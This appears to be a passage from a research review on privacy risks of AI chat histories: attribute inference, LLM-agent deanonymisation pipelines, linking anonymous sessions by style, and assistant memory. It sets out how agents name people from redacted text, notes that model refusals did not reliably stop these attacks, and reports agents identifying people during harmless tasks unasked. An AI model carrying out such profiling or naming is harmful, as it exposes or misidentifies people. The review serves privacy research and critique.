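Zaman and Garimella ran the test twenty times for each user and attribute, first on the earliest 5% of the history, then on the earliest 10%, and so on up to the whole. The table gives the percentage of users the model classified correctly at four of these points.

| | First 5% | First 25% | First 50% | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 58.6 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
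| Gender | 72.8 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| Age bracket | 43.4 | 48.7 | 51.9 | 52.0 |

More history improved accuracy, but most of the gain came early. Country accuracy rose by more than 16 points over the first quarter of the history and by 6 points over the rest. Gender accuracy hardly changed after the first extract.

Zaman and Garimella also calculated the "context needed" for each user, meaning the earliest point from which the model's answer stayed right to the end. The median was 5% of the history for both country and gender, which they describe as rapid leakage, and 70% for age. But 5% was the shortest extract they tried, and it contains about 50 messages in a history of average length. The experiment therefore can't show whether a user's first message revealed their country or whether it became clear only after several weeks of chats.

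The measure also excludes every user the model still had wrong at the end, which for age was nearly half of them. This makes the model look better than it is, especially on gender. A program that always answered "male" would have a context needed of 5% for every man, and every woman would be excluded. Llama's results somewhat resembled this. Its median was 5% for men and 20% for the women it eventually classified correctly, who were only half of the women.

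The 70% figure for age may be partly an artifact of a temporary drop in accuracy. Accuracy on age fell from 52% to 43% when the model read the first 65% of each history, then recovered to 53% at 70%. The model was therefore wrong at 65% about at least 97 of the 550 users whom it finally placed in the right age bracket. The context needed for those users can't be lower than 70%, however early the model first guessed correctly.

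More text also made the guesses less accurate for some groups, which the overall figures don't show. Between the first quarter and the whole history, accuracy rose from 52% to 69% for users aged 18 to 24, but fell from 57% to 51% for those aged 25 to 34 and from 38% to 35% for those aged 35 to 44. The model seems to have guessed younger ages more often without getting better at telling ages apart. Accuracy fell from 94% to 81% for Brazilians and rose from 85% to 95% for Indians. Perhaps some Brazilians wrote more in English over time, but this is only a guess.

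The chain rule guarantees that more messages never make an ideal reader's inferences worse on average, but this guarantee doesn't extend to language models. A model can give too much weight to the latest topic or miss an early clue among hundreds of requests for help with code.

These results could also come from single revealing messages rather than from small details combining. The filter removed explicit statements, but it didn't check whether one remaining message was enough to infer the answer. For example, a question about which blouse to wear under a sari could by itself reveal a user's probable gender and country. A longer history is more likely to contain such a message. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to run the model on each message alone and measure how much the whole history improves on the best single guess.

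### One conversation about mental health

A single conversation can also reveal a lot if it is intimate enough. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat with GPT-5.4 about feeling low. They told Claude to treat personal information as private and to deflect questions that felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript without the profile and tried to infer 21 attributes, including age, occupation, counselling and medication.

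On average, it gave an answer for nine of the 21 attributes, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. That is about seven correct attributes per conversation, or 8.5 if any of three guesses counts. From the most revealing conversation, it recovered 11 attributes with one guess each and 15 with three. That conversation was with a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree and a child at home, who treated patients in a hospital and had anxiety and depression.

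The model inferred slightly more attributes from longer conversations. The correlation between the number of user messages and the number of inferred attributes was 0.20, and it was 0.25 when Wang, Keedy and colleagues ran the same test on transcripts of real counselling sessions. Length therefore accounts for only about 4% to 6% of the variation. However, this test compares different people's conversations, and a person who talks for longer may be more guarded than one who explains everything in six messages. Following the same conversation as it grows, as Zaman and Garimella did with histories, would test more directly whether a model infers more as messages accumulate. The simulated chats also averaged only 12 user messages, so they can't show what happens over months.

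The simulated users also revealed different things from real ones. The model could infer the severity of depression in 86% of the simulated chats but only 27% of the real sessions, whereas it could infer sex in 25% of the simulated chats and 86% of the real sessions. Real people mention husbands and pregnancies in passing, while the users Claude simulated mostly discussed their symptoms. The total number of inferred attributes was almost the same for both groups, at about nine, but the study probably overstates how much a model would learn about a real user's symptoms and understates how much it would learn about their circumstances. Some of the three-guess scores also mean little. For example, the survey's distress scale has only three levels, so a model that guesses three different levels always includes the right one.

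### Personality and interests

Personality is harder to infer than country, and it is also harder to check because the right answer is a questionnaire score. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels on each of the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The model beat chance in several cases but not all. The clearest example was extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms, or about 48% if the baseline was one in three.

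In a Euronews report on the research, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) gives 61% as the highest accuracy for any trait. She also reports that the model did best with a longer chat history, but does not say by how much.

Other work on personality suggests that the kind of conversation matters at least as much as its length. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot's estimates correlated at 0.44 on average with people's questionnaire scores when it was instructed to draw out relevant information, and at about half that in more natural conversation. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three off-the-shelf models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality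 was limited.

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, found that aggregating a model's inferences makes them more reliable. If one post makes a person look more outgoing than they are and another makes them look less so, the errors partly cancel out. Aggregation doesn't remove errors that point in the same direction. If a model takes every question about Linux as a sign that the writer is a man, a woman who asks two hundred of them will look more male with each one. Such errors may be why gender accuracy in the ChatGPT histories stopped improving so early.

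Unlike most of these attributes, interests change within weeks. *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used over 120,000 public posts that 7,451 people made on five Chinese social media platforms over 30 days. A model read each person's posts in batches. After each batch, it updated a written profile and predicted which topics the person would tag next, choosing from a list in which a quarter of the options were correct. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 14 models, found 52% of the correct topics, compared with 24% for picking at random.

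Earlier posts helped some models more than others. DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 did better when they could carry the profile they had built from one batch of posts to the next. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without the earlier profile, perhaps because the latest posts contained most of the information it could use.

Wang, Duan and colleagues also had the models read all of a person's posts at once, which often worked less well than updating a profile step by step. DeepSeek's score fell from 44% to 39% and MiniMax's from 41% to 37%, while Gemini's stayed at about 50%. All three improved when the researchers divided the posts into smaller batches, so that the models revised their profiles more often. An attacker might therefore learn more from a long chat history by having a model take notes as it reads. Zaman and Garimella gave their model a longer raw extract each time, so their modest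 gains from extra history may understate what a better method could achieve. The evidence is indirect, though, because predicting a person's next hashtag is very different from inferring their age.

### The same people's searches and videos

For 212 of their Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also obtained Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. They ran the same test on each source and added religion, education, income and voting preference to the list of attributes.

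The best source varied by attribute. ChatGPT histories gave the highest weighted F1 for education (0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches were best for gender (0.90) and income (0.62), and YouTube searches were best for religion (0.83), since people look up prayers and rituals by name. Viewing histories came last on five of the six attributes, probably because people watch whatever is on and households share accounts.

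Some of these differences are tiny. ChatGPT histories scored 0.88 on gender and Google histories scored 0.90. The group included only 38 women, and the gap reflects the model recognising 20 of them from their chats and 23 from their searches. The context-needed measure also gave odd results. For age, it averaged 16% of the ChatGPT history in this group, compared with 54% among all 1,057 users.

In this comparison, chat histories seem to be about as informative as search histories, and more informative about attributes that emerge when people explain their situation. This makes it hard to argue that chat histories are uniquely revealing. The model read one source at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what a company such as Google, which runs a search engine, YouTube and a chatbot, could infer by combining sources.

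### When the guess is wrong

In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model classified 165 of the 360 women as men and 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Eighteen of these older users also gave their search and video histories, and the model placed none of them correctly from those histories either, which suggests that the problem is with the model rather than anything specific to chats.

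Zaman and Garimella asked the model to explain each answer in two or three sentences and analysed 600 of these explanations. The model cited programming, Linux and finance as signs of a man, technical skill and fluent English as signs of someone in the West, and familiarity with current software as a sign of youth. It guessed too young for some users over 45, such as those who asked about 3D modelling software. A model's explanation doesn't always give the real cause of its answer, but the errors fit these stereotypes well.

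The paper overstates one of the country errors. It says the model took roughly a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users for Americans or Britons. That would be about 140 people, but the model named the United States or the United Kingdom for only 113 users from all four countries. The paper's precision figure for India implies that the model also placed about 60 people there who lived elsewhere, many of them presumably Pakistani. Confusing two neighbouring countries that share a lot of culture is a more ordinary mistake than assuming that a good programmer must be American, although the model clearly did that too.

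A wrong guess can still harm the user. If an advertiser takes a 50-year-old female engineer for a man of 28, her age and sex stay private, but the advertiser will still act on the guess, and she may never see the job or loan adverts it shows to people like her. She probably won't know about the guess, so it will be difficult for her to correct, whatever rights the law gives her over inferred data. Zaman and Garimella therefore count two harms, exposure for people who fit the model's stereotypes and misclassification for people who don't. They also cite research which found that errors in inferred demographics can hide discrimination from advertising auditors. If an auditor's software counts half the women as men, an advert that reaches few women may look fairly distributed.

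Some of these errors come from forcing the model to answer. The gender prompt offered only "Male" and "Female", and the age prompt only the four brackets. The prompt in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* includes "undetermined" as an option and tells the model not to guess at random. An attacker who wants reliable facts about a few people would also let the model leave an attribute undetermined. An advertiser may prefer a guess about everybody, because a wrong guess does the advertiser very little harm.

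Other guesses are wrong because they are out of date. In the experiments by Wang, Duan and colleagues, the most common mistake was to predict that people would return to interests they had dropped. When the list of options included such interests, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly selected 48% of them and GPT-5-mini 72%, while nearly every model chose fewer than 10% of the random or merely popular topics. The posts used in the experiments all came from a single month. A chat history that goes back several years will include old jobs, addresses and partners, and a model with the same weakness would report some of them as current.

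## From inferred attributes to a name

A chat history might reveal that its writer is a marine biologist of about forty who works at a small aquarium in Wales and is learning Portuguese. To name this person, a reader needs outside information, such as a staff page, a LinkedIn profile or a local news story. Reporters identified Thelma Arnold this way by hand in 2006. In 2026, several research teams measured how well language models do this and how often the models name the wrong person.

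### The four steps of a match

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four steps: extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In the first step, a language model reads the text and writes a short profile of the details that distinguish the writer and are likely to stay true. The profile includes the aquarium and the Portuguese, but not a request for a pancake recipe.

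The search step compares this profile with those of many candidates. Software turns each profile into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and shortlists the candidates whose embeddings are closest to that of the original profile. This is fast enough for millions of people but imprecise, because if the profile describes a marine biologist, any marine biologist will score well.

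A language model then reads the shortlist and compares the details. It can rule out a candidate who grew up in Lisbon, because she is unlikely to be learning Portuguese, and it can give weight to an unusual match that the embedding missed.

Finally, the attacker gives each proposed match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold gives better precision but lower recall.

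The attack on Netflix ratings worked similarly but needed a table of films and dates, whereas language models can start from ordinary prose. An *agent*, a model that can run web searches and use the results to choose the next search, also does not need a prepared list of candidates. The models' refusals did not reliably prevent these attacks.

### Forum users who had already named themselves

Researchers can rarely check a match for someone who is really anonymous, so Lermen and colleagues chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal web addresses, but left in employers, universities and interests. An agent with web search then identified 226 of the 338 users (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times, giving a precision of 90%, and abstained on nearly all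 the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The agent did less well on two small groups from Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics and gave the wrong name for five. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice, it identified nine and gave the wrong name for one. Many of the career posts were about software engineering in general and mentioned no employer or project that would distinguish the writer.

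In a larger experiment, the researchers worked in the other direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99% of the proposed matches were right, embedding search alone found 4.4% of the accounts. Adding the reasoning step raised this to 45.1%, while an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. With the threshold lowered to 90%, reasoning only about doubled the share of accounts found, from 26.3% to 54.2%. Much of the benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from recognising which plausible matches are safe to accept.

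The 45.1% figure is less reliable than it looks because it corresponds to about 445 correct matches and four wrong ones, so a couple more errors could change it substantially. Lermen and colleagues also report 33.0% elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same precision and pool, without explaining the difference.

### More candidates and more to compare

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the writer. The table shows the percentage of accounts found at 90% precision as the researchers enlarged the pool of Hacker News users.

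| Candidates | Embedding search alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| 1,000 | 47.6 | 68.3 |
| 10,000 | 40.3 | 63.2 |
| 89,000 | 26.6 | 55.2 |

With reasoning, each tenfold increase in the pool lowered the share of people found by about nine percentage points. If that continued, the method would still find 45% of people among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. Nobody has tested either figure, and a pool of 100 million is a thousand times larger than the largest in the experiment.

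Activity had a stronger effect. Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the site's main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the main forum and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts, and the model could use only the users' opinions of films.

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
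| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

This is good evidence that small details add up to an identification, since a single opinion about a film is almost harmless. But the table counts films that appear in both records, which is different from the length of either record. A year of questions about seagrass helps identify the biologist only if some page connects her name with seagrass. The 241 people in the last row may also be enthusiasts with unusual tastes, who would be easier to recognise even from a few films.

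A third test more closely resembles someone abandoning one account and opening another. The researchers split each of 5,000 Reddit histories into an earlier and a later half, with at least 100 comments in each and a year between them. They then tried to match each earlier half to its later half among 10,000 candidates. Their full method linked about a third of the users at 99% precision. Both halves came from Reddit, though, and people may write differently in a chat window than on a forum.

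### Scientists interviewed by a chatbot

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI asked people how they use AI at work, after redacting some details. These transcripts are more useful than forum posts for judging the risk to chatbot users because they are conversations with a machine and the participants had not linked them to their names.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A model picked out 24 in which the scientist seemed to describe published work, and an agent searched for each publication. The agent reported seven matches with very high confidence, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. The project in the seventh interview was probably still under review, so there was no paper to find yet. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

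Some of the six publications were theses, which have a single author and therefore identify the interviewee. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates, so "six of 24" is the number of publications found, and the number of people named may be lower. In several of the interviews, no single answer identified the project. The AI interviewer kept asking follow-up questions, the same sort a helpful chatbot asks, and the combined answers made the project easy to identify.

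Lermen and colleagues tried their own agent on 33 of the scientists, who had talked about past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Li's six matches are about 5% of all 125 scientists, and these nine are about 7%. Neither team could confirm its matches with the people concerned.

Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and that the company had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That fairly describes what the redaction achieved, but participants may have understood it differently. For the larger group of non-scientists, the interviewer's script included an assurance that their answers wouldn't be personally attributed to them.

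Some of the scientists had admitted to doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues, so being named could by itself embarrass them. A name also makes further searches possible. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query. On intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers rated their own dossiers highly accurate and estimated that each represented a median of 30 hours of human work.

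### Interviews with known answers

To find out how many people such attacks miss, researchers need interviews whose subjects they know. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, created 822 such interviews. They chose people who had answered questions under their own names on Reddit's r/IAmA forum and had linked to a website about themselves. A language model extracted facts from those pages and wrote an eight-round interview with each person about AI at work. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty human judges who saw these interviews mixed with real ones could not tell them apart.

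Wen and Li gave the interviews to agents in 15 configurations, varying the model, its reasoning effort and its access to web search. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of cases. A response counted as correct if any of the names in it was right, so some correct responses also included wrong names. The models' confidence ratings were a good guide to which names were right. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those the models rated as high or very high confidence.

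Web search improved recall and precision in all four models that Wen and Li tested with and without it. Without search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which anyone can download, still identified 15% to 28% of the subjects using only what they had learned in training. The older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%.

When search was available, the main difficulty was finding the right page. The best configuration retrieved a page with the subject's name for only 53.3% of the interviews. Once the name was in the results, the models identified the right person 91% of the time.

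About half of the facts that the language model had extracted from the websites made it into the interviews. Of these, 47.7% came up in the first answer and 52.3% over the next seven, so a privacy tool that checked only the opening message would miss more than half of them. But the first answer contained only about a sixth of the interviewee's words, so it was much denser in personal facts than the others, partly because Wen and Li had instructed the model to make it the most detailed. They didn't run the attack on shortened interviews, so it is unclear how many of the subjects the agents could have named from the first answer alone.

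### What protected the interviewees

Wen and Li tried several protections on 143 of the interviews. The table gives the percentage of subjects correctly named, as an average over 12 configurations and separately for two of the models. The unprotected scores are so high because at least one configuration had already identified the subject of each of the 143 interviews.

| | Average | Kimi K3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
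|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.1 | 97.2 | 42.7 |
| Named entities masked | 62.0 | 85.3 | 35.0 |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9 | 65.0 | 18.2 |
| Identifying passages redacted | 35.1 | 54.5 | 10.5 |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2 | 56.6 | 14.7 |
| Privacy instruction to the model | 21.6 | 7.0 | 47.6 |

Masking named entities, such as people, places and organisations, was the least effective defence, because someone's role, their project and the years they spent on it can identify them without any names. Redacting identifying passages worked better because a model trained on records of earlier attacks chose the passages. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well as redaction, but it makes the interview useless to anyone who wants to know what the person does. Several models also flagged the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors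 and still named the right person.

The privacy instruction, which told the model not to identify anyone, had the lowest average, but the results were very uneven. Two configurations, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro, named nobody correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people than before.

Even among the responses that obeyed the instruction and withheld a name, 37% came from runs in which the agent had already retrieved it, and 58% still described the person in substantial detail. One response gave a research fellow's field, two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, which is probably enough to find the name with a search. Such an instruction also protects people only if whoever runs the model chooses to include it, and an attacker with a downloaded model can leave it out.

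### Why the success rates differ so much

The highest rates come from people who were easy to find. Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn profiles have made little effort to be anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. The subjects of the synthetic interviews all had websites. A model wrote the interviews from those sites, with instructions to include as many of the facts as it naturally could, so the facts an agent searched for were already on a web page. More than 40% of the subjects were journalists, filmmakers or company founders.

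Occupation made a large difference even within this group. When only confident answers were counted, the average configuration identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. A professor's university, research topic and publications are all indexed online and rarely fit anyone else, while dozens of actors can share the same credits.

Wen and Li also ran agents on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and got 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. For a match to count as verified, the agents normally had to identify the same person in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. That rule filters out lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake three times, so the true number could be lower. It could also be higher, because the rule is strict and GPT-5.4-mini, a fairly small model, did most of the work. The identification rate was higher among scientists than among other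 workers, and only three of the 43 were creative professionals.

For an ordinary user whose single conversation becomes public, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 67%, though an interview that opens by asking about someone's job is more revealing than most chats. A full chat history might be considerably riskier, since it can contain a thousand messages instead of eight answers. None of these experiments tried to name a person from months of their chats. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It included redacted records of people's interactions with AI and found that agents could link some of the profiles to specific individuals. In a separate benchmark, the agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked.

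### When the person isn't in the pool

In most of the tests by Lermen and colleagues, every target had a match waiting among the candidates. Outside an experiment, many don't. If the biologist has no LinkedIn profile, a search of LinkedIn can't find her, but it may well find another marine biologist and name him. Precision therefore depends on π, the share of writers who are in the pool at all:

Precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

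T is the share of writers in the pool whom the method names correctly, W is the share of those writers whom it names incorrectly, and F is the share of writers outside the pool to whom it gives any name. The first two terms in the denominator cover names given to writers in the pool, and the last covers names given to writers outside it, which are always wrong.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 chat histories and a method with T = 50%, W = 2% and F = 3%. These numbers are invented.

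| Writers in the pool | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (100%) | 5,000 | 200 | 96% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 2,500 | 250 | 91% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 500 | 290 | 63% |
| 100 (1%) | 50 | 299 | 14% |

The method is the same in every row and always finds half of the people who can be found, but in the last row, six out of seven names belong to someone who didn't write the messages. The attacker can't tell which row applies without knowing who is in the pool.

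A stricter threshold helps. If it cut T to 20% and F to 0.1%, the attacker in the last row would get 20 right names and about ten wrong ones. That may be enough for someone who can check each name by hand, perhaps with a phone call. If an employer or a police force acted on the list without checking it, about a third of the people affected would have been wrongly identified.

The results on Wen and Li's real interviews are similar. Their agents named an individual in 72 of the interviews that went on to repeated testing, and only 42 of those names held up. On the synthetic interviews, where everyone had a website, about nine in ten of the names the strong models gave confidently were right. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and different checks.

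Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about the attacker's chances. They calculate that if only one writer in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision. Among a million writers, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine of them. To keep its precision at 90%, it could wrongly name at most one of the other 999,900. The researchers tested only about 5,000 writers without a match, so the result must rest on a threshold at which they saw no false matches. Zero in 5,000 is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 0.06%, which would produce about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones. Their figure might be correct, but the experiment is far too small to establish it.

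### Linking sessions held without an account

Some people avoid building up a long history by using a chatbot without logging in, or through a proxy service that forwards their messages without their account details. But if a reader can tell that the same person wrote two sessions, they can combine everything revealed in both.

Writing habits are one way to link a chat history to a name. People have favourite filler words, punctuation and spelling mistakes, which tend to stay the same when the subject changes. People also differ in how quickly they reply, whether they paste the chatbot's answers back into their questions, and what time of day they write.

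Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Chatbot Knows It's You*, tested such signals on 1,755 real ChatGPT conversations by 442 people. They trained a classifier to judge whether the same person had written two conversations, then tested it on people whose conversations were not in the training data. In the hardest version, where the same person's two conversations were always about different topics, the classifier scored an AUC of 92%. This means that, given one same-author pair and one different-author pair, it gives the same-author pair the higher score 92% of the time.

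It scored almost 89% when it read only the chatbot's replies. A chatbot adapts its answers to the user's style and requests, so deleting the user's messages doesn't remove all trace of the user. Role-play and creative writing were easier to link than technical or legal questions, where people tend to sound alike.

An AUC of 92% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because base rates matter even more here than in the search for a name. About 27% of the pairs in the hardest test had the same author, but someone who starts with one session and searches 10,000 others for the same author may have only three or four to find. The classifier's F1 score in that test was 76%. If its precision and recall were both at that level, it would have wrongly linked about 9% of the different-author pairs. At that rate, it would link about 900 strangers' sessions to the first one. The researchers also left out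 conversations of fewer than four turns, which carried hardly any signal, and many anonymous sessions are short.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) sets a more realistic task. A provider has the past chats of its registered users, some of whom switch to an anonymous proxy. The provider compares the embedding of each anonymous conversation with those of the past chats, then either names an account or decides that the writer is unknown. In WildChat, a collection of general ChatGPT conversations, this method correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the known users. In SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents, it did so for 50% to 75%, but that test included only about 30 known users.

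These results came at a threshold where the method also wrongly linked up to 10% of the people who had no earlier chats. If half the anonymous users had earlier chats and half did not, at least half of the links for WildChat users would be wrong. For the programmers, up to 83% to 88% of the links could be right. An embedding also captures what people write about, and a programmer may work on one project for months, so the programmers' higher figure probably reflects subject matter as much as writing habits.

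More history didn't necessarily make users easier to identify, because older chats were less useful than recent ones and adding them brought in more candidate users to confuse with the right one. Tools that rewrite messages in a neutral style did little to prevent identification. The researchers count a user as found if even one conversation is linked correctly, so a tool has to disguise all of a user's conversations to protect that user.

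For now, style and timing help rank sessions by how likely they are to have the same author, especially on a service with few users or when a reader has other clues. They are weak evidence that two particular sessions among thousands have the same author.

A model may already be able to recognize the writing of people who publish a great deal. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. The model identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public, and gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing was in the training data, so the same test would probably fail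 for someone who has never posted anything. Chats also provide less text than a conference review. The median user contribution was 45 words in the WildChat conversations that Pham and colleagues used.

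## How an assistant's memory adds to what can be inferred

An assistant with persistent memory keeps its notes with the user's account, so nobody has to link a logged-in user's sessions by writing style or timing. The notes bring together details scattered across many chats. They also affect the assistant's replies, which can lead people to reveal more than they otherwise would.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store

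ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, was a list of short notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT added notes only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on many past chats and picks out details that may be useful later, even if the user didn't ask it to remember them. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a major upgrade to this process on 4 June 2026. ChatGPT now keeps one broad summary of the user, although some users can switch back to the list.

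ChatGPT's memory summary is updated over time. After a holiday, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so an outdated plan becomes a travel record. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

Claude saves notes by topic during a chat. An older version, which some business customers still have, instead rewrites a summary of past chats every 24 hours. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats for passages relevant to the current question (*retrieval*). By default it doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores immigration status or criminal history, even on request, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It does store "the people and places in your work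 and life", which include many quasi-identifiers.

Gemini can draw on past chats and connected Google apps, and the past-chats setting was on by default when Google introduced it. Users can also save facts about themselves, such as being an English teacher or not owning a car, two examples from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

To delete a fact, a user has to find every copy of it. ChatGPT keeps chats and the notes saved from them separately, so deleting one leaves the other. Claude's current version also keeps notes after the chats they came from are deleted. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it less likely to bring a fact up but doesn't delete the fact from its source. ChatGPT users also can't rely on the summary to check what is stored, because OpenAI states that the summary leaves some things out.

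Memory also makes a single chat more revealing. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks only for takeaway food that is still available tonight, and ChatGPT starts its search from a particular neighbourhood in California. Anyone who obtained that chat would learn roughly where the user lives, even though the user had mentioned this in a different chat.

### A short profile from a long history

The invented hospital worker from earlier revealed four details in four chats over nine months. Someone reading the full history would have to find them among hundreds of recipes and spreadsheet formulas. An assistant's memory might combine them in one sentence, such as "Works hospital nights, commutes by ferry, has school-age twins and plays in a brass band." This is close to the profile an attacker's model writes in the first step of a matching attack. Attackers prefer lasting details, and so do providers,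 because they are the most useful for personalising later replies.

A summary can't contain more information about a person than the chats it came from. In the notation used earlier, if a model computes a summary S from the messages M and nothing else, then I(A; S) ≤ I(A; M) for any attribute A. This is the *data processing inequality*. Summarising usually loses details such as spelling habits or the time of each message, but it makes the rest much quicker to read and easier to steal. Memory can increase the total information only by changing what the user writes next.

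### Notes on 65 real users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the notes that ChatGPT saved about real people. Eighty users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to the researchers. The data contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these entries unprompted, and only 84 (4%) followed a message with an explicit request, which the researchers detected by words such as "remember" or "store".

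GPT-4o labelled 7% of the memory entries as containing information about health, religion or another category that European law specially protects. But 54% of participants had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless asked. ChatGPT had stored names for 63% of participants, so a thief might not need to re-identify them. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels for legally defined personal data matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time.

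About half of the memory entries described a state of mind, most often a wish or a plan. One entry recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors, which reveals something about the user's health, income and habits.

Most notes reflected what people had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana." Some notes looked unsupported only because GPT-4o didn't have the files the user had uploaded. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 3.4 when GPT-4o was given only the message that triggered the note, and 4.1 when it was also given the user's earlier messages in the conversation. This suggests that ChatGPT based some notes on several messages.

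Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's history. A long history contains most common words anyway, so this overlap is weak evidence that the memories are accurate.

The data predate the June 2026 redesign and cover only saved notes. In the same conversations, GPT-4o found personal data in 12,784 of the 20,921 queries that had not produced a saved note. A process that reads whole chats in the background can use that data too.

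### The same users with and without memory

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, by Masahiro Kaneko, Hiromi Arai and Timothy Baldwin, tested whether an assistant's memory changes what people say to it. The researchers built 300 simulated users from real respondents to the US Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. Each user had 24 attributes, including age, occupation, citizenship, health insurance and number of vehicles. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Each user brought 80 everyday requests to the assistant, in separate sessions of up to ten exchanges. The researchers ran the assistant on four models.

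After every session, the assistant's model summarised the conversation and added the summary to a record. In one version of the experiment, the assistant could consult this record when replying. In the other, the model built the record in the same way, but the assistant never saw it during a conversation. The users and their requests were identical in both versions, so any difference between the final records must come from the assistant's use of memory.

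Every five sessions, the model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. The researchers defined leakage after session s as

Leak(s) = (1/N) Σₚ Σₐ wₐ · 1[ŷₚₐ(s) = yₚₐ]

Here N is the number of users, yₚₐ is person p's true value for attribute a, and ŷₚₐ(s) is the model's guess. The bracketed term is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise, and an answer of "undetermined" counts as wrong. The weights wₐ add up to 1, so leakage is a weighted share of correct answers.

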